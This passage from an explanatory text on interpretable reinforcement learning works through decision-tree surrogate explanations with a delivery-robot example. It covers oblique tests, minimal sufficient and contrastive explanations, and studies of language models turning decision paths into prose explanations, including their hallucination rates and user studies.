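The battery adds 44.4 points if it comes first and 41.25 if it comes second, an average of about 42.8. Distance changes the share by −11.25 or −14.4, an average of about −12.8. The two averages again add up to the 30 points between root and leaf. Distance has a negative effect under all three calculations, so that finding does not depend on the tree's layout. However, all three measure influence on the tree's prediction, not on the robot.

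### Other kinds of test

A test on one feature is the easiest kind to read, but understanding it may still require domain knowledge. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, studied a controller for heating and ventilation and found that the carbon dioxide level was the dominant predictor of its decisions. A condition such as "carbon dioxide above a certain level" is easier to understand for a reader who knows that people exhale the gas, so a high reading suggests an occupied room.

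Single-feature tests are also a poor fit for some policies. The charge that a robot needs depends on its distance from the charger, so it would be sensible for the robot to charge whenever its battery falls below some multiple of that distance. On a plot of battery against distance, the boundary between charging and delivering would then be a slanted line, which single-feature tests can only approximate with a staircase. An *oblique* tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

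w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≤ t

A single oblique test, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can reproduce the slanted line exactly. Engelhardt and colleagues found an oblique tree of depth 2 that solves LunarLander, a landing task with eight features, while trees with single-feature tests did not reach the required score even at depth 10. But each test in the oblique tree has eight weights and a threshold, so a path of two tests contains 18 numbers. Step 4 of the extraction also no longer works, because weighted sums do not reduce to one interval per feature.

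How readable such a test is depends on how many features it combines. For MountainCar, one oblique test is enough:

0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. Solved for velocity, the boundary is v = 0.0042 + 0.0089x. Over the whole track this lies between about −0.006 and 0.010, while the car's velocity ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. The rule therefore amounts to accelerating in the direction in which the car is already moving. The equivalent test for CartPole resists this treatment:

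4.904x − 0.1829v + 19.1497θ + 1.5203ω ≤ −0.0003

The test uses a weighted sum of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, which has no direct physical meaning. Engelhardt and colleagues varied each weight in turn and measured the effect on the tree's reward. The angle mattered most, and they could set the weight on the cart's velocity to zero without reducing the reward. In many other tests they examined, the feature with the largest weight was not the most important one, so a reader can't judge importance by the size of the weights alone. Their analysis shows which features the tree needs to balance the pole over a whole run. To see why the tree pushed left at one moment, a reader would instead compare the four terms of the sum at that moment.

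The leaves can also be more complex. In the linear model U-trees of Liu and colleagues, a leaf contains a linear formula for the expected future reward of an action instead of a fixed choice. At battery 15 and distance 25, the formulas for the delivery robot should give values close to 8 for charging and 2 for delivering. An explanation is then the path plus a comparison of formulas, and the preferred action may change within a single region. Stieger considers this unnecessary if the aim is only to replicate an agent's behaviour. Soft trees send a state down several branches at once, so no single path leads to the action.

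### Images and text

These tests need features that a person can name. Single pixels don't qualify, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their method does not work on images. For Pac-Man they wrote their own description of the state. For each of four directions, it records whether there is a wall and whether there is a ghost within three cells. It also records where the closest food is and whether the ghosts are frightened. No path can therefore include a test for a ghost four cells away, and if the agent reacted to one, the explanation of its move would have to use other features.

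Sieusahai and Guzdial generate the features automatically for agents that play Atari games. Their program treats the most common colour on the screen as background and groups adjoining pixels of the same colour into objects, or *sprites*. The features are each sprite's appearance, position, and velocity. The program calculates velocity by comparing successive frames. They then fit an ordinary decision tree to these features and the agent's actions, so a path can refer to a paddle's position instead of a pixel's brightness.

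The quality of the explanation now depends on the sprites as well as the tree. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle of the same colour, and the program records a third kind of object whenever the two touch. In Boxing, the fighters' moving arms keep producing new shapes, and the features omit the fighters' positions relative to each other. The Boxing tree was among the least accurate, and it did even worse on runs not used to train it.

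The first three levels of the Breakout tree all test the paddle. One test, for example, checks whether the paddle is already moving left, and if it is, the tree's action is to keep moving left. Sieusahai and Guzdial think this matches human intuition. The path is good evidence about what predicts the next move, but the paddle is moving left because the agent has just moved it left, so the path doesn't explain why the agent chose left in the first place.

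They also prove that a frame can be recovered from its sprites, so the conversion loses no information. The features are therefore rich enough to support an accurate tree, but the agent received pixels and may not represent the screen in terms of balls and paddles.

Sieusahai and Guzdial expect that domains which rely on natural language will need their own, non-trivial conversions. For an agent that answers customers' messages, somebody would have to define features such as "the customer asks for a refund" and build a classifier to detect them. If the classifier misclassified a message, the path would contain a false condition, and the matching check would not detect the error if the tree and the agent still chose the same action.

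## Which conditions matter, and what would have changed the action

Tree A's rule for the delivery robot has two conditions, battery at most 20 and distance over 10, but in this case only the battery affects the tree's action. With the battery at 15, the tree's action is to charge whether the charger is 25 metres away or 5. The path includes a distance test because every state with the battery at most 40 goes through it, but the test changes the action only for those with the battery above 20.

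### Minimal sufficient conditions

A *sufficient condition* is a set of conditions that fixes the tree's action whatever the other features are. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, define when such a set is *minimal*. Let T be the tree, a its action in the state to be explained, and E a set of conditions that the state satisfies. E is a minimal sufficient condition if

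- every state s that satisfies all of E has T(s) = a, and
- for every smaller set E′ ⊂ E, some state s satisfies all of E′ and has T(s) ≠ a.

The full list of conditions on a path is always sufficient, because every state that satisfies it reaches the same leaf, but some of the conditions may be superfluous. For the robot, "battery at most 20" is sufficient by itself, whereas "distance over 10" is not, because the tree's action is to deliver when the battery is at 70. The explanation therefore shrinks to "the battery was at 20 per cent or below". A sufficient set of conditions is minimal if removing any one of them would make it insufficient. The same state may have several minimal sufficient sets, and these may differ in length.

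The condition is sufficient for the tree to predict charging, but the robot kept delivering in 8 of the 20 training states in this leaf. Without the condition on distance, the rule also covers more states, including some of the 18 in which the robot charged within 10 metres of the charger. The robot charged in 60 to 79 per cent of the training states that satisfy the shorter rule, depending on how many of those 18 had the battery at 20 or below.

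Distance is superfluous here, although it had a negative effect in all three earlier calculations of influence. Those calculations concerned the *share* of charging. With the battery at 15, moving the charger within 10 metres would raise that share from 60 to 100 per cent, but the majority action is to charge in both cases. An explanation of the tree's action alone can therefore leave distance out. If it also reports the 60 per cent, it should keep distance, because distance separates this leaf from the one where the robot always charged.

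### Why paths contain unneeded tests

The robot's path has an unneeded condition because of how tree A is laid out. Here is another tree:

- Battery at most 20?
  - Yes: **charge**
  - No: battery at most 40?
    - No: **deliver**
    - Yes: distance at most 10?
      - Yes: **charge**
      - No: **deliver**

This tree chooses the same action as tree A in every state and has the same number of leaves. But at battery 15 and distance 25, its path has one condition instead of three and does not include distance. Two trees with identical behaviour can therefore explain the same action differently. In this case, both paths reduce to the same minimal sufficient condition, "battery at most 20".

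A better layout is not always available. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function of n yes-or-no features, arranged in pairs, whose output is 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or … or (xₙ₋₁ and xₙ)

For four features, standard learning programs produce this tree:

- x₁ = 1?
  - Yes: x₂ = 1?
    - Yes: **1**
    - No: x₃ = 1?
      - No: **0**
      - Yes: x₄ = 1?
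        - Yes: **1**
        - No: **0**
  - No: x₃ = 1?
    - No: **0**
    - Yes: x₄ = 1?
      - Yes: **1**
      - No: **0**

The path for the state (1, 0, 1, 1) tests all four features, yet x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 guarantee the output whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Removing any node would still make the tree wrong for some state. The tests on x₁ and x₂ are needed for states such as (1, 1, 0, 0), and states where x₁ and x₂ are not both 1 must go through them before reaching the tests on x₃ and x₄.

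The same thing happens with more pairs. If every pair is (1, 0) except the last, which is (1, 1), the path has n conditions, but two are enough. With 20 features, 18 conditions would be superfluous. A short tree therefore does not guarantee short reasons, and pruning would not help, because the path has superfluous conditions even though the tree has no superfluous nodes.

### Finding the conditions that can go

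To check whether a path needs a particular condition, an engineer can list the paths that end in a different action. Each of them contradicts at least one condition on the original path, since otherwise some state would reach two leaves. The engineer then removes the condition and checks whether every listed path still contradicts at least one of the remaining conditions. If so, every state that satisfies the remaining conditions leads to the original action, so the removed condition is unnecessary.

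Tree A has two paths to *deliver*. One requires the battery to be over 40, and the other requires it to be over 20 and at most 40 with the charger more than 10 metres away. The condition on distance can be dropped because "battery at most 20" already rules out both paths. The condition on the battery has to stay, since "distance over 10" is compatible with either path.

For the state (1, 0, 1, 1) in the four-feature tree, the check looks like this:

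| Path to output 0 | Conditions of the state's path that rule it out |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₄ = 1 |

A sufficient condition must include at least one entry from every row. The last two rows have only one entry each, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, and every row above them contains at least one of these two entries.

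An engineer can find a minimal sufficient set of conditions by testing each condition in turn and removing it if the remaining ones still guarantee the tree's action. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, point out that adding conditions to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. One pass is therefore enough, because a condition that was needed at one stage is still needed after others are removed. The order of testing can affect which minimal set the engineer is left with.

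The 2020 algorithm's running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size for one path, and with the cube for all paths. For classifiers in general, answering the same question may require repeated calls to a solver for logical problems that have no known fast algorithm. Trees are easier because their paths list every way of reaching a different output.

Izza and colleagues measured how common unneeded conditions are in trees grown on 80 public datasets with two learning programs. Interpretable AI searches for an optimal tree, here with a maximum depth of 6, and ITI builds and prunes trees without that limit. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9 per cent of those in ITI's had at least one unneeded condition. These paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 per cent of all possible combinations of feature values, respectively, and up to 98 per cent for some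 trees. Removing the unneeded conditions took well under a second per tree on average.

The share of paths with unneeded conditions varied widely between datasets. It was 80 per cent in Interpretable AI's tree for classifying mushrooms, but 6 per cent in ITI's tree for recognising letters, which was 46 levels deep. On the affected paths, the average share of conditions that were unneeded ranged from 9 to 65 per cent. The researchers report that allowing greater depth usually made redundancy more common, which suggests that it would be common in surrogate trees 15 or 20 levels deep. This is an extrapolation, because the trees studied classified records and did not imitate agents.

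Trees that are provably optimal for their size and accuracy have the same problem, as Izza and colleagues found in 2022, and so do trees printed in textbooks. One textbook tree predicts whether somebody will read or skip a message. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path includes conditions on all three properties, but "short" and "by a known author" are enough to determine the prediction. A reader could wrongly conclude from the path that it mattered whether the message was a follow-up.

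### A rule for the region or a reason for one state

Suppose the robot charges with the battery at 15 and the charger 5 metres away. In tree A, the path is now "battery at most 40, distance at most 10". This path is minimal, because neither condition can be removed without making the rule too broad. Without the distance limit, it would include states such as battery 30 and distance 25, where the tree chooses to deliver, and without the battery limit it would include battery 70. But distance is irrelevant in this state, because the tree charges at any distance when the battery is at 15.

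These findings are compatible. A minimal set of the path's conditions must guarantee the action for every state in the region, and it needs the distance condition because the action depends on distance when the battery is between 20 and 40. A minimal set of one state's exact values only has to guarantee the action when those values stay the same, and here "battery = 15" is enough.

Exact values can make the explanation too narrow. In an example from the 2022 paper, a tree predicts reoffending for a 25-year-old with two prior offences. With exact values, the explanation is "two priors and aged 25". With the path's limits, it is "two or three priors and aged 25 or under", which covers more of the cases where the prediction holds. This is still too narrow, because the prediction would be the same with more than three priors. The paper leaves this further widening to future work.

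Tree A has a similar case. Its rule for delivering at battery 30 and distance 25 is "battery over 20 and at most 40, distance over 10". Both features are necessary, so a test that removes whole features leaves the rule unchanged. But the upper limit of 40 is unnecessary, because the action above 40 is also to deliver. Checking each limit separately would give the clearer rule "battery over 20 and distance over 10".

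A sufficient condition can even use features that the path does not test. The 2020 paper has a tree with four yes-or-no features in which the state (1, 1, 1, 1) follows a path that tests only x₁ and x₃. Fixing both at 1 guarantees the output, and neither can be dropped without losing that guarantee. But fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 1 also guarantees the output, whatever x₁ is. These are the tree's two minimal sufficient conditions for this state, so it would be too strong to call x₁ *the* reason for the output, even when explaining only the tree.

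### The 32-condition path

The path that Zhang and colleagues print in their search-and-rescue prompt has many redundant conditions because its features depend on one another. Of its 32 conditions, 18 concern position, 13 for the engineer and 5 for the medic. These 18 reduce to two because each agent is in exactly one room. Another 11 concern rubble, which is present in two of the rooms tested and absent from nine. Two more each require that a room has no victim, and one requires that somebody has explored a room.

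The test for unneeded conditions would miss this because "every state" in the definition means every combination of feature values. The two agents' positions are encoded as 40 yes-or-no features, one for each agent in each of the 20 rooms. These features have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of values, but at most 400 can occur.

Suppose an engineer adds the rescuer's actual position, room (0, 2), to the list. Since the rescuer can be in only one room at a time, all 13 statements about where the rescuer is not become redundant. Some may still be necessary under the formal test, however. If a path to another action requires the rescuer to be in room (3, 4), removing "not in (3, 4)" admits a state in which the rescuer is in both rooms at once. That state counts as an exception to the rule, so the condition stays.

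One remedy is to restrict the definition to states that can occur. Another is to replace the 20 yes-or-no features with a single feature, the engineer's room, which has 20 values. The 13 conditions then become one, "the engineer's room is one of these seven", and Izza and colleagues' test can handle conditions of that form.

Other facts about an environment can shorten a path in the same way. In the search-and-rescue game, a room known to contain rubble must already have been explored. The Pac-Man path in the same appendix lists food to the south, no food to the north and no food to the west. These features record the direction of the closest food, so if there is only one direction, the first condition implies the other two.

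We can also use the combined conditions on position to check the explanation that accompanies the path. A human expert wrote that the engineer may be moving east to clear the rubble in room (2, 2). The position conditions leave seven possible rooms, and the tree chooses east in all of them if the other conditions hold. Moving east brings the engineer closer to room (2, 2) from only four of the seven, and in one of the other three the engineer is already there. It brings the engineer closer to the rubble in room (3, 4), which is also on the path, from all seven. The expert's reading is plausible for an engineer in room (0, 2), who is much nearer to room (2, 2) than to room (3, 4), but the rule as a whole fits room (3, 4) better as the target. Working out which conditions the tree needed would also require examining its other paths.

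### Why not another action?

Someone who asks why the robot charged may have expected it to deliver. A *contrastive explanation* states what would have had to differ for another action to be chosen. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues define it as a set of features Y for which some state s′ exists such that

s′ᵢ = sᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and T(s′) ≠ T(s)

and no smaller set will do. In other words, changing the features in Y can change the tree's action while everything else stays the same.

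The answers come from the paths to other leaves. For each leaf with the desired action, the engineer notes which of its conditions the present state fails and how far the features would have to move. At battery 15 and distance 25, tree A offers two ways to get to *deliver*:

| Path to *deliver* | Condition that the state fails | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Battery over 40 | battery over 40 | from 15 to just over 40 |
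| Battery over 20 and at most 40, distance over 10 | battery over 20 | from 15 to just over 20 |

The smaller change gives the better answer. If the battery had been just over 20, the tree's action would have been to deliver. Changing the distance alone would have made no difference. When two leaves require changes to different features, someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one per cent of charge, because the tree doesn't specify this.

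The robot's record supports part of this answer. It delivered in all 12 training states with the battery above 20 and at most 40 and the charger more than 10 metres away. But "it would have delivered above 20" also suggests that it would not have delivered below 20, and the robot delivered in 8 of the 20 training states there. An engineer with access to the agent can find where the action really changes by querying the agent at battery 21 and distance 25, then lowering the battery step by step.

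At battery 30 and distance 5, tree A's action is *charge*, and both readings are needed to guarantee it. Raising the battery above 40 or the distance above 10 can alone change the action to *deliver*. In general, every minimal sufficient set of features shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise the action could change while every feature in the sufficient set kept its value.

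When the agent has more than two actions, the question must specify the alternative. The definition above allows any other action, but someone who asks "why not attack?" wants only the paths that end in *attack*.

### Moving one threshold at a time

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues find contrasts without comparing all the leaves. Their Algorithm 1 starts from the path of the action that the agent took:

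1. Take the test closest to the leaf.
2. Set its feature to a value 0.01 beyond the threshold, on the other side.
3. Look up the tree's action in the altered state.
4. If it is the action asked about, report the actual and altered values. Otherwise, continue with the next test towards the root.

One example is a StarCraft II agent with three barracks. The tests on its decision path are "at most 5 allied units" and "more than 2 barracks", and the user asks why the agent did not build another barracks. The algorithm lowers the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99, which changes the tree's action to building a barracks. The explanation contrasts these two numbers and adds the agent's goals, which come from a separate causal model.

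For the delivery robot at battery 15 and distance 25, the test closest to the leaf is "battery at most 20". Setting the battery to 20.01 changes the tree's action to *deliver*, so the algorithm finds the right contrast at once.

The order of the tests can affect which contrast the user hears. At battery 30 and distance 5, the algorithm would change the distance to 10.01 and stop, although raising the battery to 40.01 would also work. At battery 15 and distance 5, changing the distance does not help, so the algorithm moves up the tree and sets the battery to 40.01. It would not find that raising the battery to 20.01 and the distance to 10.01 together also works, with a much smaller change in charge. Changing one feature at a time is fast and gives simple answers, but it can miss the closest state with the other action.

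A more serious problem is that the altered state may be impossible, since no player can have 1.99 barracks. This matters little here, because two barracks would also lead to the other action. But rounding to the nearest whole number does not always work. If the path had required *at most* 2 barracks, the algorithm would have changed the value to 2.01, which rounds back to 2, whereas the correct contrast would be 3.

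Features that depend on one another cause errors that rounding cannot fix. Suppose a user asks why the engineer in the rescue game, who is in room (0, 2), did not take another action, and the algorithm reverses the condition "the engineer is not in room (1, 4)". The altered input places the engineer in both rooms. The tree still returns an action because it can process any list of numbers, so the user might be told "it would have gone north if it had been in room (1, 4)". Moving the engineer to room (1, 4) also requires clearing the feature for room (0, 2). The original path does not test that feature, but the new branch may, and clearing it could then change the tree's action.

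The agent's network would produce an output even for an impossible state, such as one with an engineer in two places, but that output would be little evidence of how the agent behaves in situations it could face. Querying the agent therefore does not fix a contrast that relies on such a state. A safer method is to search the recorded states for the closest one in which the agent took the other action. That state is certainly possible, and the agent's choice in it is recorded, but it may differ from the original state in more features than the user wants to hear about.

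### Whether contrasts help people

People often explain events by comparing them with what they expected, so contrastive explanations might be easier to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this with decision trees that described an agent's whole policy in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. A *complete* tree gave the agent's action at every leaf. A *contrastive* tree gave the action only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and its other leaves read "same as Alice". Participants had already memorised Alice's policy, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if the way was blocked.

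Participants saw a position in the maze and a tree, and had to predict the agent's move. Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large trees had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. Each participant answered one question for each type of tree in each of the four size combinations. The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. They told the rest to put accuracy before speed, and used response time as the main measure.

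| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster with | Rated easier | Correct: complete / contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no significant difference | complete | 86% / 80% |
| small | large | complete | complete | 83% / 72% |
| large | large | complete | no significant difference | 90% / 80% |
| large | small | no significant difference | no significant difference | 84% / 92% |

No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, and contrastive trees did not significantly outperform complete ones on any measure, even when they had only about half as many leaves. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a smaller tree. They also expect that contrastive trees might do better when the complete tree is too large to read comfortably, but they did not test this.

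The result is a reason not to assume that a contrastive or shorter explanation is easier to use. It applies less to the answer "the robot would have delivered with the battery just over 20". Participants had to combine a tree with a memorised policy, whereas someone who asks "why not deliver?" has already supplied the alternative and gets back a single threshold. The trees also matched their policies in at least 99 per cent of states, so participants never faced a contrast that held for the tree but not for the agent.

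## Putting a path into words with a language model

Even a shortened path is a list of conditions, and a reader may not see what the agent was trying to do. Zhang and colleagues give the path to a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and have it write the explanation. The model can pick out the conditions that seem important and connect them in a sentence or two. It can also add things that are not in the path, such as a goal.

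### From conditions to a prompt

A short program first turns each condition into a sentence with a fixed template. A test on the feature for rubble in room (3, 4) becomes "room (3, 4) contains rubble" or "room (3, 4) doesn't contain rubble", depending on the outcome. The sentences go into a *prompt*, the text to which the language model responds. The prompt has four parts:

1. a description of the environment, with its rules and the available actions
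2. a description of what the list of conditions means
3. three examples, each with a list of conditions, an action, and an explanation by a human expert
4. the path and the action to explain

The first three parts stay the same for every question about an environment, and the program fills in the fourth. Nobody has to retrain the language model, which is useful because there are few human-written explanations of agents' behaviour to train it on.

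The description of the environment partly serves to correct the language model's errors. In the search-and-rescue game, GPT-4, the OpenAI model used for most of the results below, reversed north and south and treated rubble as blocking movement, so the researchers added a sentence on each point.

The second part of the prompt states that the agent "chooses to look at a subset of features" and that these features relate directly to why it acted. For a network like the delivery robot's, the first claim is false, because the network receives every feature and the tree selected the subset. The second claim is unproven. Nothing in the prompt would lead a language model to tell the user that the agent may have depended on something else.

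The explanations in the examples are also guesses, because the expert wrote each one from the conditions and the action without knowing what kind of policy the agent followed. One example comes from an engineer that explores the whole building before it clears any rubble, and the expert wrote that it was mainly looking for rubble. That could be right late in a run, when no rooms are left to explore. But the model still learns from such examples to infer a purpose from a path without confirmation.

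### What the answer adds

The printed Pac-Man example has eight conditions. There is food to the south but not to the north or west, a wall to the east but not to the north or west, and no ghost to the south or west. Pac-Man moves south. The expert attributes the move to the food in the south and the lack of a ghost there, which together make "a safe path to increase Pacman's score".

This explanation uses only two of the eight conditions. It also adds the goal of earning points, which can't come from the conditions because the score is not one of the features. The expert knows from the game that food earns points.

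The word "safe" is also an addition, and a doubtful one. In the prompts for two comparison methods, the same explanation accompanies a full description of a state that meets all eight conditions. The ghosts in that state are frightened, so Pac-Man can eat them for extra points, and a ghost to the south would have been an opportunity rather than a danger. The path has no test for whether the ghosts are frightened, so someone reading only the path would naturally assume that they are not, as is usual.

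A language model's additions to a path can mislead even when every fact is right. Suppose a model receives the delivery robot's conditions "battery at most 20" and "distance over 10" and writes, "The robot went to charge because its battery was nearly empty and the charger was some way off, so it had to leave early to avoid running flat."

| Part of the explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
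| The battery was nearly empty | The condition on the battery, reworded |
| The charger was some way off | The condition on distance, reworded |
| The distance was a reason to charge | General knowledge about robots and chargers |
| The robot wanted to avoid running flat | General knowledge about robots and chargers |

The third part contradicts the record, in which the robot charged less often when the charger was further away. The language model described what a sensible robot would do, which is to charge earlier when the charger is far away. An engineer could reduce the risk of this error by including in the prompt how much each test changes the share of charging, so that the model could write "although" instead of "and".

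The path is no evidence for the fourth part, though that part may well be true, particularly if the robot's makers set a penalty for running out of charge.

### Tests on agents with known strategies

Checking such additions requires knowing why the agent acted. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the agents' policies by hand in all three of their environments, so they could look up each agent's strategy and current target. The drawback is that none of the agents in these tests was a trained neural network.

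In the search-and-rescue game, agents with the *Search* strategy explore every room before they deal with rubble or victims. Agents with the *Rescue* strategy deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and agents with the *Fixed* strategy ignore both and move in a set pattern. GPT-4 explained their actions from one of three kinds of input: the path, a few recorded states and the actions taken in them ("samples"), or only the current state and action. A human expert graded 20 explanations for each combination of strategy, input and situation, half about the medic and half about the engineer.

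In "far" states, the agent needed more than one step to achieve its goal, and in "near" states its current action would achieve it. In "ambiguous" states, the Search and Rescue strategies would lead to the same action now but different actions on the next step. The table gives the percentage of explanations that named the right strategy, followed by the percentage that named the exact goal, such as the room the agent was heading for.

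| Strategy | Situation | From the path | From samples | From the current state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | far | 90 / 25 | 40 / 5 | 20 / 15 |
| Search | near | 100 / 70 | 70 / 95 | 40 / 90 |
| Search | ambiguous | 90 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Rescue | far | 70 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 25 / 25 |
| Rescue | near | 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 | 90 / 95 |
| Rescue | ambiguous | 90 / 85 | 60 / 75 | 70 / 75 |

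The ambiguous states provide the best evidence for using paths. When the agent was following Search, GPT-4 named the strategy in 18 of 20 explanations from paths and in none of the 40 produced without them. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 assumed by default that an agent in a rescue game would rescue, which also explains why it did fairly well without a path when the agent was following Rescue. With a path, it avoided this error under Search because the path consisted largely of tests on whether rooms had been explored. For the Fixed agents, whose behaviour is even less expected, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 80 per cent of cases from paths, 5 per cent from samples, and none from the current state only.

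GPT-4 was much worse at naming the exact goal of a Search agent than that of a Rescue agent. When given paths, it named the Search agent's goal correctly in only 25 per cent of far states and 35 per cent of ambiguous ones, although it identified the right type of target in 75 and 80 per cent respectively. This is probably because many rooms may be unexplored at once, and one path can cover states in which the agent is heading for different rooms. Rubble is in fewer places, so a Rescue agent's target is easier to guess.

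In near states under Search, GPT-4 did worse with paths than with some other inputs. It named the exact goal in 70 per cent of explanations from paths, compared with 95 per cent from samples and 90 per cent from the current state only. Anyone who sees the whole map and the agent's next step can tell which room the agent is about to enter, but the path may not test that room.

The format of the inputs also favoured paths in the comparison. GPT-4 received each path as plain sentences but full states as rows of zeros and ones. The researchers used numbers for the states to save space, since one state took about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) as sentences and 440 as numbers. Some of the errors with the other inputs may come from misreading the numbers. Language models now accept much longer prompts, so researchers could repeat the comparison with many samples written as sentences.

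In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the true reason for each action and had it rank the explanations produced from the three inputs. The test covered 100 actions per setting, with explanations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. The researchers report that explanations produced from paths ranked highest across environments and models, and that changing the prompt format made little difference. However, a ranking only identifies the best of the three explanations, and all three could be wrong.

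### Predicting the next move

If an explanation captures what an agent is doing, it should help to predict what the agent does next. The researchers had GPT-4 explain each agent's behaviour and then predict its next action from that explanation. When the explanations were based on decision paths, GPT-4 predicted correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time in five of the six situations in the table.

The exception was the near states under Rescue, where the language model was right in only 40 per cent of cases with a path, compared with 75 per cent with samples and 65 per cent with the current state only. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to how local a path is. It contains the tests that led to the current action, which completes the current goal. For instance, an engineer's path to removing a piece of rubble need not include the locations of other rubble, but the engineer's next move depends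 on them.

The same would happen with the delivery robot. The path "battery at most 20, distance over 10" leads to charging. The action for a well-charged battery is on another path of tree A, which is not in the language model's prompt. The researchers suggest adding the full current state to the prompt. In the near states under Search, GPT-4 still correctly predicted 80 per cent of the next actions, perhaps because those paths test the exploration status of many rooms, which also matters for the next step.

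A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation is correct. Given samples from a Fixed agent, GPT-4 predicted the next move in 65 per cent of cases but never identified the reason for it. It based its predictions on the agent's repeated moves north and south, and on the fact that an agent in the northernmost row cannot go further north. Given decision paths instead, it predicted 40 per cent of the moves but identified the reason in 25 per cent.

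### False statements in worded paths

Language models are prone to *hallucination*, or presenting false information as fact. In the experiments, hallucinations included false claims about the state and wrong assumptions about the agent. For search and rescue, *Understanding Your Agent* reports hallucinations in 0 to 15 per cent of the explanations generated from paths and 12 to 60 per cent of those generated from the current state only, depending on the strategy and situation.

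More information did not always help. For the Fixed agents, the rate was 5 per cent with paths, 57 per cent with samples, and 30 per cent with only the current state. Zhang and colleagues think that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had no data on the agent's behaviour. It then made fewer false claims but also explained less.

A language model can add a lot to a path and still have a low rate of hallucination. For example, "to increase Pacman's score" is not in the path, but a grader who compares it with the game would find nothing false. Errors about goals can also be impossible to detect at the time. In an example that the researchers later used to instruct participants, a medic moves west, and the explanation is that it wants to rescue a victim in the next room. The medic then walks past the victim, which shows that the explanation was wrong.

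### Follow-up questions and missing features

Users can also question a language model about its explanation. In the first version of the method, from 2023, Zhang and colleagues give a conversation about a medic that moved towards an unexplored room. The user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 answers that the victim is not in the behaviour representation, so either the victim was missing from the observation or the medic did not take the victim into account, which could be a flaw in its decision-making.

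GPT-4 was following its instructions. According to the prompt, an important fact missing from the path may not matter to the agent's current behaviour. But a feature can be missing because the tree did not need to test it at that point.

For example, the two trees for the delivery robot are equivalent, but only tree A tests the distance at battery 15 and distance 25. A language model with these instructions might tell a user that the robot considered how far away the charger was if it is given tree A's path, and that the robot ignored it if given the other tree's path, even though the robot is the same. To find out whether the distance affects the robot's action, an engineer would have to change the distance and see whether the action changes.

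Two small studies suggest that people want to ask follow-up questions mainly when an agent surprises them. *Understanding Your Agent* reports the larger one, in which 10 participants had five minutes to question the language model about each action and gave 40 ratings in all. They found the conversation helpful for Search agents but not for Rescue agents. Many of them, like GPT-4, had expected the agents to rescue. A confident but mistaken answer could also do the most harm when an agent surprises users, because they cannot fall back on their own expectations.

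### What readers gained

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested paths written out in words with 29 participants, most of them university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent in the search-and-rescue game and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false, and predicted again. The explanation was a language model's wording of the path, a language model's explanation from samples, the template sentences alone, or a human expert's text.

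Participants predicted significantly better with the worded paths than with templates, explanations from samples, or no explanation. How much better is uncertain, because the main text and the appendix match the same three odds ratios to different comparisons. An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the worded paths. In the main text, the ratio is about 14 against samples, 18 against templates and 4 against no explanation. In the appendix, it is about 18 against samples, 4 against templates and 14 against no explanation.

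This advantage is the best measure of what the language model contributes, since a template and a worded path start from the same conditions. Part of it probably comes from choosing which features to mention. In the first 2023 study, the language model and the human experts emphasised much the same features, whereas the templates often mentioned rooms that an agent was not in. The added goals probably helped too, because somebody who believes that the engineer is after rubble can work out its next move from the map.

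Such goals were likely to fit these agents, whose hand-written strategies consisted of exploring, clearing and rescuing. A trained network may have learned behaviours that serve no recognisable purpose. If the language model supplied a purpose anyway, it could lead readers to the wrong prediction. The study did not include an agent of this kind.

Predictions were not significantly more accurate with either the language model's wording of the paths or human explanations (p = 0.455). This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because only 16 pairs of answers differed in whether the prediction was correct. The p-value corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of those pairs, and a significant difference would have required a split of at least 13 to 3.

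In a second task, participants compared two explanations and rated which was more helpful. Two earlier studies had asked similar questions, and the results do not agree:

| Study | Participants | Worded path or template | Worded path or samples | Worded path or human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 2023 | 32 | path preferred | not compared | human not preferred |
| Second study, 2023 | 40 | path preferred | path preferred | human not preferred |
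| 2025 | 29 | path preferred | no significant difference | human preferred |

People consistently prefer prose to a list of template sentences. It is unclear whether they prefer a worded path to other prose. The preference for explanations from samples is also hard to interpret, because some participants said these explanations did not match the agent's strategy but still rated them as equal or better. They reasoned that the explanation could have been valid for a different agent. Helpfulness ratings therefore cannot replace checking whether an explanation is true.

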